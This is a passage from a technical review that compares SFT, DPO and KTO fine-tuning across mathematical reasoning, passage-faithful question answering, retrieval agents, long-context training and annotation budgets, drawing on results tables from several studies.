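| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

DPO cost the first two models 7.0 and 16.2 points and Qwen2-7B-SFT 61.0, and it added 0.9 to DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT. The pattern on MATH was similar, with no change for DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT and a fall from 53.9 to 20.0 for Qwen2-7B-SFT. (The paper prints that fall as 23.9 points, but it is 33.9.)

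Xu and colleagues blame the way DPO assigns credit. Suppose the rejected solution to the pens problem reads "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2. The total is £6." Only the last sentence is wrong, but DPO lowers the probability of all three with the same weight. It also raises the probability of the chosen solution, but the two effects cancel only on an opening that both solutions share, and solutions usually differ in wording long before they differ in substance. If the chosen solution opens with "Three pens cost £2", the effects cancel on almost none of the text, and DPO makes the two correct sentences in the rejected solution less likely.

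The problem grows as solutions get longer. If one step in ten contains the mistake, about nine tenths of the reduction in probability falls on other steps. Conversely, when a chosen solution reaches the right answer by luck, training raises the probability of any bad steps that came before it. Over many pairs, good steps appear in both chosen and rejected solutions, so some of these effects average out. But the signal about the mistakes is still weak and, as the previous section explained, correct solutions may lose probability along with wrong ones.

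This can't fully explain a fall to 27%, because Oh and colleagues also trained on whole solutions and got DPO's best result in mathematics. A drop that large suggests that the training run was unstable. Xu and colleagues list one learning rate and one β for preference training, and those values may have been wrong for DPO on some of the models.

### Judging the steps

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same loss as DPO but changes the training data. Each prompt contains the problem and the correct steps so far. The chosen answer is a correct next step and the rejected answer is a wrong one, so training never lowers the probability of the correct steps before the mistake. The method requires finding the first mistake in every rejected solution, which Lai and colleagues used GPT-4 to do.

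In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Step-DPO avoided DPO's losses but gained little. Each score in the table has a standard error of about one point, so gains of 0.1 and 0.2 are too small to distinguish from zero. On MATH, Step-DPO gained about a point on three models and lost 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B-SFT.

Full-Step-DPO trains on every step and weights each one by a score from a process reward model, a second network that estimates how likely a step is to belong to a successful solution. Researchers usually train such a model by generating several continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. Xu and colleagues simplified this by sampling 32 solutions per problem and labelling every step 1 if its solution ended correctly and 0 if it did not. Many of these labels are wrong, but steps that often occur in successful solutions still get higher scores. Adding continuations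 changed the final system's accuracy by only about a point.

If step $i$ of a chosen solution has score $r_i$, the weight on its gradient is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

where γ sets how much the scores matter. In a rejected solution, γ has a minus sign, so the steps with the lowest scores get the strongest downward push. This method improved all four models, by 1.0 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.5 to 2.4 on MATH.

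The step scores may explain only part of the improvement. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so a step can weigh at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as much as another step in the same solution. Such a small difference in weight is unlikely to turn a 61-point loss into a one-point gain. The formula also makes the weights in each solution add up to 1, whereas DPO gives every step a weight of 1, which makes long solutions count for more than short ones. Xu and colleagues describe their method with γ at zero as ordinary DPO, but that version would still average over the steps, while DPO adds them up. A run with γ at zero on Qwen2-7B-SFT would show how much of the improvement comes from the averaging.

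Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DPO on the Step-DPO dataset, and it averaged 44.2, compared with 47.9 when trained on whole solutions it had written itself. They suggest that the Step-DPO steps were less useful because another model had written them. The comparison shows that step-level labels don't always beat whole-solution labels on a model's own work. It doesn't establish that step-level labels are worse, because the two runs also differed in who wrote the training data.

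Good step labels are also hard to get. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* still describes reliable scoring of individual steps in mathematics as a challenge.

### Wrong digits

In an early study, *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) created mistakes instead of searching for them. They split the solutions in GSM8K's training set into 34,197 single steps. The correct next step was the chosen answer, and the same step with random digits was the rejected one. For example, "4 groups at £2 cost £8" might become "4 groups at £7 cost £3".

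They trained Falcon2-11B with SFT on the correct steps and then with DPO on the pairs. AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, tested whether the skill carried over:

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 |
| SFT | 55.4 | 30.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.9 | 35.0 |

From the same data, IPO reached 56.4 on GSM8K, ORPO 55.4 and KTO 54.6, even though Lahlou and colleagues tuned each method separately. KTO scored no better than the untrained model. Random digits almost guarantee a wrong step, so the labels here are clean, and DPO again beat KTO on clean labels, by a wider margin than in most of Oh and colleagues' comparisons.

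SFT had already used all the correct steps, so DPO's gain of 3.5 points can't come from new demonstrations, but it could come from the additional training. Lahlou and colleagues did not test a longer SFT stage, but they found that fewer passes of SFT gave better results on AQuA, so more passes probably wouldn't have helped there.

The GSM8K score depended on how the rejected steps were produced. When Gemma-2B-it, a small model, wrote them, the score fell to 53.7, even though the researchers scrambled the digits in those steps too. It fell to 51.4 with three such steps for each correct one, whereas three random-digit versions of each step raised it to 59.3. This is likely because Gemma's steps differ from the dataset's in style, so DPO can easily learn to tell them apart without using arithmetic. It can't do this when only the digits differ. Very similar pairs carry a higher risk of likelihood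 displacement, but here that risk evidently did not outweigh the benefit.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

The chosen and rejected answers can also differ in length. In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on 17,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They then built about 10,000 pairs, with reused long solutions as the chosen answers and short solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the rejected ones. In four fifths of the pairs, both solutions reached the same final answer, so the pairs mainly taught the model to reason at greater length.

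SFT raised the average over five tests from 49.6 to 55.3, and DPO raised it to 57.4. Yang and colleagues describe DPO's contribution as an 8.6% improvement in accuracy. That figure is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AIME, where two more correct answers out of 30 count as a gain of over 33%. Without AIME, DPO raises the average by 0.9 points.

Their results for DeepSeek's own distilled 7-billion-parameter model call for the same caution. DPO raised the model's MATH score from 87.4 to 91.2 on a sample of 500 problems, a gain of 19 correct answers, but its AIME score fell from 56.7 to 43.3, a loss of four.

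Yang and colleagues also present DPO as a way past a plateau. During SFT, accuracy on the same 500 problems levelled off after about 1,200 steps, so further passes over the data seemed to offer little. DPO then barely improved accuracy on this test, raising the final SFT score from 82.8 to 83.4, a gain of three problems, while the average solution grew by 35%.

Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More Tokens*, wanted shorter reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of each problem and compressed long solutions accordingly, removing 79% to 91% of their length. SFT trained two distilled reasoning models to reproduce the compressed solutions, and DPO trained them to prefer the compressed solutions to the originals. The table averages accuracy over five mathematics tests and gives the mean number of tokens in a MATH solution:

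| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 3,588 | 60.9 | 3,050 |
| SFT | 37.3 | 526 | 45.3 | 474 |
| DPO | 47.3 | 3,864 | 56.1 | 3,062 |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.0 | 3,269 | 59.5 | 2,745 |

SFT shortened solutions by about 85% and lowered accuracy by 12 points on one model and 16 on the other. Waheed and colleagues conclude that models learn length and format from SFT and accurate reasoning from DPO. DPO alone gave higher accuracy than SFT, but both models were still less accurate than before training. SFT followed by DPO gave the best balance of length and accuracy. Solutions were about a tenth shorter, and accuracy rose slightly on one model and fell slightly on the other.

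Every preference pair favoured the shorter solution, yet DPO alone did not shorten the MATH solutions, and DPO after SFT made them about six times longer. The training limit of 4,096 tokens per example may have cut off the ends of many long solutions, hiding part of the contrast between the two solutions in a pair. Whatever the cause, DPO seems to have restored the models' earlier way of reasoning more than it taught them a new one.

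SFT probably lost accuracy because the compression was so severe. In the same study's experiments with images, where GPT-4o-mini removed only 17% to 50% of the text, SFT kept a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MathVision, a test of problems with diagrams, at 14%. DPO alone lowered the score to 9%, and SFT followed by DPO raised it to 18%.

### Bringing reasoning back

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, accidentally damaged their models' reasoning. They wanted Qwen3 models that reason in Cantonese, but had to rely on machine-translated reasoning traces, many of which were short. They also removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's training examples so that it could still answer directly. After SFT, that model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of answers. The 30-billion-parameter model still reasoned, but its reasoning on a set of test prompts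 was about a tenth as long as before.

The team used DPO as a repair. Each SFT model wrote four answers to a prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them, partly on whether the reasoning was complete and in Cantonese. High-scoring answers became the chosen ones and low-scoring answers the rejected ones. These are the average scores on HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests of academic subjects, language and local culture:

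| Stage | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After SFT | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| After DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |

DPO recovered half of the drop in the smaller model's score but less than a fifth of the drop in the larger model's. Reinforcement learning with a checker then brought the larger model's score to 73.2. The scores after DPO are probably too low because the scoring program missed some correct answers. The preference pairs also favoured longer final answers, so the models learned to write explanations where the test asked for a single letter.

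These scores are indirect evidence about structured reasoning, because HKCanto-Eval is not a mathematics test. They do show that a model can still be capable of reasoning after it stops doing so by default, since the chosen answers came from the damaged models themselves. The damage came from the demonstrations, whose missing and shortened reasoning SFT reproduced, as it had with the compressed solutions of Waheed and colleagues. SFT on complete traces might have avoided it.

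### More SFT as the control

In most of these studies DPO came after SFT, so the improvement might have come from training for longer. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Sequent-Prover*, on a task close to formal logic. Their models translate a problem into SMT-LIB, a formal language for constraints, and send the result to Z3, a program that checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. To prove a conclusion, the model uses Z3 to check whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If Z3 finds this impossible, the conclusion follows from the premises as the model has written them. The model receives each result and can correct its translation before it answers.

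The training data came from a teacher model's attempts. Attempts with the right answer and a sound formal program served as demonstrations for SFT and then as the chosen answers for DPO. The rejected answers were failed attempts or correct ones with weak formal support.

Over 37 benchmarks, SFT raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 85.6% to 96.0%, and DPO then raised it to 97.0%. The share of problems the model solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 89.2% after SFT and to 91.7% after DPO. SFT therefore produced about nine tenths of the improvement on both measures. The 27-billion-parameter model already solved 97.7% of problems on all four attempts, but SFT lowered this to 97.1% before DPO raised it to 98.6%.

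For the control, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the DPO stage with more SFT that used the same amount of computation. They tested the 4-billion-parameter versions on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of four attempts right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
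| SFT, then DPO with three quality levels | 58.6 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

Extra SFT (second row) produced the same three-point gain in reliability as DPO, so that gain can't be attributed to DPO specifically. DPO still led extra SFT by 1.2 points in average accuracy and 1.8 points in problems solved at least once, but with 1,000 problems, differences of that size could be due to chance. The method in the last row treated the same three grades of attempt as separate levels of preference, and it scored below extra SFT on every measure. How the researchers arranged the pairs mattered at least as much as whether they used DPO.

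More SFT hurt performance in the Olmo 3 experiment, where the demonstrations were unchecked. Ganguly and colleagues kept only attempts that had passed several checks, which may explain why more SFT helped their model. Extra SFT is a serious alternative to DPO when the model can still learn from the demonstrations.

*PO-KGQA* (Agarwal, Singh and Bedathur, 2026) applied preference training to another kind of formal translation, in which small models turn questions into queries for a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. With little training data, the method outperformed other alignment techniques based on fine-tuning by about 9% on average on complex benchmarks such as KQA Pro. That gain is for the whole framework and doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected queries.

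### Where each method won

SFT won where the demonstrations were correct, complete and better than what the model could reliably write. It produced most of the gain in *Sequent-Prover*, and it improved results more than twice as much as DPO in the long-reasoning experiment by Yang and colleagues. It did badly when the demonstrations were missing most of their reasoning, and it added little when they were only the model's own correct answers.

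DPO clearly outperformed SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base, Falcon2-11B and Olmo 3. All three models could already write out solutions, and SFT on the available correct answers helped little or even made them worse. The preference pairs ranged from a model's own right and wrong solutions to single steps with scrambled digits, so no single method of making pairs explains DPO's success. A capable starting model doesn't explain it either, because DPO damaged three capable models in *Full-Step-DPO*. Developers who use DPO for mathematics therefore need to test accuracy during training and keep the SFT model as a fallback.

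KTO's large lead on GSM8K came from training on general chat preferences, where labels are noisy. When the labels came from a program or from deliberately corrupting answers, KTO beat DPO on one model out of four, by less than a point. KTO's advantage seems to be in handling noisy feedback, which is less common for problems with checkable answers.

For structured reasoning, the rule of thumb holds best as advice about what to add after a model has learned to write solutions. The evidence here for reading it as advice to skip SFT comes mainly from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had already learned to write solutions in pretraining.

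## Results on questions answered from a supplied text

The rule of thumb is to use SFT for questions answered from a supplied text. The evidence supports this mainly when the text states the answer plainly and no other information competes with it. When a passage contradicts what the model learned earlier in training, ordinary SFT can make the model less faithful to the passage, and DPO on preference pairs built around such conflicts has sometimes helped a great deal. Agents that search through several documents also gained more from DPO than from SFT.

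These results don't show which method is best for passage-based questions, because none of the main studies trained SFT, DPO and KTO on the same set of such questions with equal tuning for each. Saeidi et al. and Ethayarajh et al. tested all three methods on passages but trained them on general chat data. The studies that used training data built for this task compare only SFT and DPO, so there is almost no evidence about how KTO performs when trained on such data.

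### Why SFT should suit short answers

Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the question asks when it opened. The only correct answer is a few tokens long. SFT on "1932" already makes every other date less likely, so a rejected "1923" adds no information. Comparisons carry more information for a summary or an essay, where many answers are acceptable but some are better.

The usual preference data also does little to train a model to read a passage. People or judge models pick the answer that is more helpful, detailed or polite, and if both answers reflect a correct reading of the passage, the pair doesn't train the model to use it. The scores fit this. On BoolQ, SFT, DPO and KTO were within two points of one another in tests by Saeidi and colleagues. On TyDiQA, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO added 0.2 points to the SFT model's score. Pairs from small Qwen models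 raised Tülu's MATH score by 11.4 points but its DROP score by only 0.8.

These results show that training on general preference pairs does little to improve answers drawn from a supplied text, but they don't show that SFT does more. General SFT data also has few examples that depend on a text in the prompt. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report that such examples are rare in all three instruction datasets they measured. They suspect that models learn from this data to give the user's text too little weight.

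### Clinical notes and patient messages

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested SFT and DPO on four kinds of clinical text. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, chose the best version on a development set, and trained it further with DPO. Both stages used the same preferred answers.

| Task | Llama 3: before | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
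|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Triage by urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Triage by provider (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Clinical reasoning (% correct) | 7 | 28 | 36 | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Summarisation (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

(F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds; 1 is perfect. For Mistral's provider triage after SFT, the paper gives 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another.)

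The classification task is the closest to extracting an answer. The model had to decide whether a short case described a urinary tract infection, which required both urinary symptoms and white blood cells in the urine. SFT on 300 examples almost solved the task, so DPO could improve on it only slightly.

The triage task had no such explicit rule. One physician had sorted real patient messages by whether they were urgent and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. SFT hardly helped. DPO produced large gains on three of the four combinations of model and task, but slightly lowered F1 for Mistral on urgency.

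Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, whereas contrasting good and bad answers allows deeper comprehension. The triage result is odd evidence for this because each decision had only two possible labels, so the rejected answer added no information, as in the earlier test with pairs of Quora questions. DPO's gain must have come from how it trained the model. For instance, it may have helped that DPO puts no weight on wording that both answers share.

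The other two tasks are weaker evidence about reading. The reasoning questions came from medical board exams, which describe a patient but also require medical knowledge that the text doesn't supply. Summaries depend on the text alone, but GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. A small language model, Llama 2, wrote the rejected ones, so the grading may have partly rewarded DPO for moving towards GPT-4's style. Comparisons should still help with summarisation, because a discharge note has many acceptable summaries.

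### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

Suppose that a prompt contains a page from a 1998 textbook and asks how many planets the book lists. The page says nine. A model trained on recent text remembers eight, and gives "eight" a probability of 80%, "nine" 15% and all other answers together 5%. If each answer is a single token, this is how one training record pushes the scores of the possible answers, before the method applies its own weight:

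| Training record | "nine" | "eight" | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: "nine" | +0.85 | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| DPO: "nine" preferred to "eight" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| KTO: "nine" desirable | +0.85 | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| KTO: "eight" undesirable | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

SFT and DPO push the model in nearly the same direction here. The remembered answer, "eight", holds most of the probability, so when SFT raises the probability of "nine", the answer in the supplied text, most of the increase already comes from "eight". In KTO, a thumbs-down on "eight" has a much weaker effect because it doesn't identify the right answer. Users may also never give that thumbs-down, since someone who checks the answer against an encyclopedia instead of the supplied text would give "eight" a thumbs-up.

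The favoured answer in all four records is "nine", so the model could learn either to read the page or to avoid whatever answer it remembers. The second habit would fail on a current textbook that says eight. With examples from current textbooks, the model can answer "eight" from memory without reading the page. Good training data therefore needs both kinds of example.

Following the supplied text is not always right, because the text may be out of date or false, and some users want the model to point that out. Faithfulness tests measure whether the model can follow the text when the task calls for it.

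### How fine-tuning can weaken reliance on the passage

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general instruction datasets. They repeatedly tested during training whether the models followed texts that contradict common knowledge. The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about invented world events, and requests to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

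Faithfulness, the share of answers that followed the supplied text, rose at first and then fell. For Llama 2 on the TULU dataset, it rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples was not the cause.

Meanwhile, the models' average score kept rising on standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia passage. A developer who watched only these scores would have missed the decline, because the passages in SQuAD mostly agree with what a model has already learned.

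Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause. Keeping only the examples that came with an input text, about 30% of the Alpaca dataset, did not prevent the decline. Training on SQuAD did not prevent it either, even though every answer is in the passage. They prevented it on both datasets by removing the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text.

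They explain this with two kinds of example. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model must read it to learn which instrument Emmy played. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know. In a simplified model with a single attention layer, the score of an answer is roughly

$$\text{score} = a_{\text{passage}}\, s_{\text{passage}} + a_{\text{subject}}\, s_{\text{memory}}$$

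The two $a$ terms are the model's attention to the passage and to the subject of the question. The two $s$ terms are how strongly the passage and the model's stored information about the subject each support the answer.

Early in training, the Emmy examples have the highest loss, so they dominate the gradient and shift attention towards the passage. Once the model uses the passage well, their loss is small. The Einstein examples then have more influence, and they shift attention back to the subject because memory supports their answers more strongly than the passage does. Goyal and colleagues prove this reversal over two training steps in the simplified model. In Llama 2, average attention to the passage also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

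To remedy this, the researchers added examples to Alpaca in which the passage contradicts the model's memory, equal to 10% of the dataset's size. The model then followed the altered biographies more often, but did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. That is the risk in the planets example, where a model learns to avoid remembered answers even when the passage confirms them.

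This is stronger evidence against careless SFT data than against SFT itself. The study doesn't include DPO, and a preference pair has the same flaw if its chosen answer matches both the passage and the model's memory, because the model can then learn to rank the pair correctly from memory without using the passage.

### Pairs built around the conflict

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built pairs without this flaw. They had GPT-4 write short descriptions containing well-known facts from Wikidata, an open database, then replaced a key name in each description with another of the same type. In one altered description, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the American head of state. If the question is who leads Moore's country, the answer faithful to the passage is Komšić, and the answer from memory is Charles III.

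The resulting benchmark, ConFiQA, has 6,000 questions in each of three sets. One set needs a single altered fact. The other two need chains of two to four facts, with either one fact altered or all of them. For DPO, the chosen answer reasons from the altered passage and the rejected answer reasons from the real facts. For the SFT control, Bi and colleagues trained on the chosen answers alone. They also tried a prompt that presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". These are the percentages of answers that followed the passage in the single-fact set:

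| Model | Before | Bob prompt, no training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

DPO's gains are far too large to be chance, and they carried over to another dataset, Natural Questions, which is built from real search queries. On altered passages from that dataset, the DPO models followed the passage in 89% to 98% of answers, compared with 52% to 62% for the SFT models. The chosen and rejected answers share much of their wording, which can cause likelihood displacement, but here it evidently did not stop the faithful answers from becoming more common.

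Training on conflicts also did little harm to the models' memory. On TruthfulQA, without a passage, the share of questions they answered correctly changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. However, Bi and colleagues did not test passages that agree with memory, the case in which training on Goyal's conflict data caused harm.

The SFT result is harder to believe. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalise the goal of following the passage. But SFT changed the scores by at most 2.1 points across all four models and all three sets, even though its training data contained exactly the kind of answer that the test rewards. As the planets example shows, SFT on a faithful answer should lower the probability of a confidently remembered answer almost as directly as DPO does. The near-zero effect suggests that the SFT runs were too short or too gentle to change the models much.

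### A retest with the opposite winner

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* gives a second look at Context-DPO, as a baseline for another method. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) proposes ProbeRAG, which breaks a passage into single statements and drops the irrelevant ones. A small classifier then reads the model's internal activations to detect statements that contradict its memory, and the program marks them. Finally, SFT trains the model to answer correctly, with an added loss term that rewards attention to the marked statements. All the trained methods used the same ConFiQA training questions. The scores measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, on single-fact questions:

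| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.5 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Context-DPO | 83.7 | 72.3 | 66.4 |
| ProbeRAG | 93.1 | 95.7 | 95.1 |

Context-DPO again helped Llama a great deal, but it helped Mistral much less and Qwen3 not at all. Qwen3 had room to improve, since CANOE, a reinforcement-learning method, brought it to 92.2. None of Qwen3's ten scores across the study's benchmarks moved by more than 0.3 points after Context-DPO, so this run, too, seems to have left the model almost unchanged. In both papers, the training that had little or no effect was a baseline for the proposed method. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so these two results are better evidence of how the baselines were tuned than of how well SFT or DPO works.

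One of the paper's ablations removes the classifier, so there are no marked statements for the extra loss term to act on. This is in effect ordinary SFT on shortened passages. It scored 87.6 on Llama and 88.6 on Qwen3, above Context-DPO on both. Shortening the passages may account for much of that advantage, but the result still weakens the claim that SFT can't teach faithfulness. On two other benchmarks, the same version did worse than the untrained Llama, dropping from 66.9 to 61.7 on FaithEval and from 64.5 to 58.1 on SQuAD. As in Goyal's experiments, the benefit was mostly limited to data similar to the training data.

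The most closely matched comparison favours DPO, but on a related task. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains judges, which decide which of two answers a legal text supports better. SFT and DPO used the same data, learning rate and number of passes. SFT raised accuracy by 3.5 points on one benchmark and 1.9 on another, while DPO raised it by 15.9 and 35.3. Training on rejected answers should matter more for a judge, which has to tell better answers from worse ones, than for a model that only has to answer. The shared learning rate may also have suited one method better, since the best rate for DPO may be a poor one for SFT.

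### Combining several documents

Many questions need facts from more than one text, and some supplied texts may be irrelevant. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, adding unhelpful passages on a similar topic lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 71% to 59%. After DPO, Bi and colleagues' models followed the passage in 70% to 92% of single-fact answers, but in only 47% to 55% when they had to link several altered facts.

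*RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B agents that look up their own documents. At each step an agent proposed several actions, each either a search query or a final answer, and GPT-4o ranked them, favouring queries that were necessary, precise and not repetitive. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer. SFT used the top-ranked actions, and DPO used the same actions paired with lower-ranked ones.

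The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from MedQA, a medical exam. The table averages four tests, with word overlap as the score for three of them and accuracy for MedQA:

| Agent | How it uses documents | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Searches once, then answers | 46.5 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| ReAct | Searches repeatedly | 45.0 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
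| Search-o1 | Searches repeatedly | 51.8 | 55.2 | 58.2 |
| ReSearch | Searches repeatedly | 54.7 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

SFT was slightly better for the agent that searches once, and DPO was better for the three that search repeatedly. A later version of the study adds PPO on the same data and shows the same split between SFT and DPO.

The averages are somewhat noisy because one of the tests, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions. Without it, DPO's lead shrinks from 3.2 to 0.9 points for ReAct but grows to 4.6 for Search-o1 and 3.2 for ReSearch. About three quarters of SFT's one-point lead on the RAG agent comes from HotpotQA and most of the rest from Bamboogle. The two methods score the same on MedQA.

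Xiong and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to the search queries. This is plausible, because a question has many possible queries and a ranking shows which ones waste a step. It also means that the result is only partly about reading, since an agent that finds better documents will answer more questions correctly even if it reads no better. Consistent with this, the RAG agent, which only had to learn to answer, did not gain more from DPO than from supervised fine-tuning.

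The researchers also tested a method that uses the rankings without training the agent itself. They trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons and used it to choose among the agent's proposed actions at each step. This scored higher than either training method, with 55.6 for RAG, 56.5 for ReAct, 61.0 for Search-o1 and 62.4 for ReSearch, but the agent has to generate several candidates for every action.

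### Very long inputs

Good answers about very long documents are hard to collect, because somebody has to read the whole document to write or check one. *LongPO* (2025) avoids this by using a model's skill with short texts. It takes a short chunk from a long document and has the model write a question about it. The model then answers twice, once from the chunk alone and once from the full document. LongPO treats the answer from the chunk as the chosen one and the other as the rejected one.

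In training, both answers come after the full document, so the model learns to respond to a long text as it would if it had only the relevant part. Once it can handle documents of one length, the process repeats with longer ones, and the improved model writes the new pairs. No person or stronger model has to supply answers.

The pairs have two weaknesses. If the model already finds the relevant part of the document, its two answers may be equally good, and DPO will then train on a meaningless difference. Each question also comes from a single chunk, so the pairs teach a model to locate information more than to connect facts far apart in the document.

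SFT can help with long inputs as well. Wang and colleagues propose marking the training examples whose answers depend on the supplied text, so that the model learns a separate behaviour for them. This improved results on simple tasks that rely on a supplied text, such as finding one planted sentence in a long document. On harder tests such as DROP, the improvement was larger when the training data contained more examples that depended on a text.

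LongPO's data would also allow the three-way comparison that is missing for shorter passages. SFT could train on the answers from the chunks, DPO on the preference pairs, and KTO on the same answers labelled individually, all from one set of documents. Testing on questions that need facts from several chunks would then show whether any method teaches a model to do more than find the right paragraph.

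## Data, order of training and cost

A developer's budget for training data often decides which method they use. Most comparisons of SFT, DPO and KTO take the data as given, but *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations for SFT and preference data for a later stage of DPO or KTO.

### Dividing the budget

The study covers more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following instructions (tested on IFEval) and school mathematics (tested on GSM8K). Budgets went up to 20,000 examples, each a demonstration or a preference pair. For each budget, the researchers used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples for SFT and the rest for preference training.

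Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. Above that, results tended to improve as the share of preference data grew, as long as some of the examples were still used for SFT. A good split could help more than extra data. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT. KTO showed a similar pattern to DPO. In mathematics, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone.

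The results don't isolate the value of rejected answers. In mathematics, for example, the demonstrations and preference pairs used different problems, so changing the split between them also changed which problems the model saw.

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), Wang, Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks, so the exact split often matters little. But 10% is a generous tolerance. If the best split scores 80 on GSM8K, a split that scores 72 still counts as close, and eight points is more than most of the differences between DPO and KTO.

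They recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding those within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the larger model. In their tests, the chosen split was within 5% of the best on the larger model 94% of the time. They left out budgets below 5,000 examples because scores there were noisy and sometimes fell as the budget grew, so the 1,000-example threshold is approximate. Both studies also trained on data that closely matched the test, so their advice may not apply to general chat data.

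*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how to split compute between SFT and reinforcement learning, rather than examples between SFT and DPO. In the model, SFT alone is best at small budgets because reinforcement learning makes little progress at first. Raghavendra and colleagues also found SFT alone best at small annotation budgets, but in their results a larger budget shifted the best split away from SFT. In the compute model, a larger fine-tuning budget for a given pretrained model shifts it towards SFT.

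### The cold-start problem

Preference training did poorly when it started directly from a base model, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. Small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before preference training raised results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

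The cause seems to be the format of the answers. The mathematics task called for numbered steps followed by a final number, but the base model often replied with a single phrase, even when its instructions asked for steps. One test question concerned a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels. One pair of heels cost $33 and the other cost twice as much, so the boots cost $104. Four versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered as follows:

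| Training | Average length of 50 answers (characters) | Answer to the boots question |
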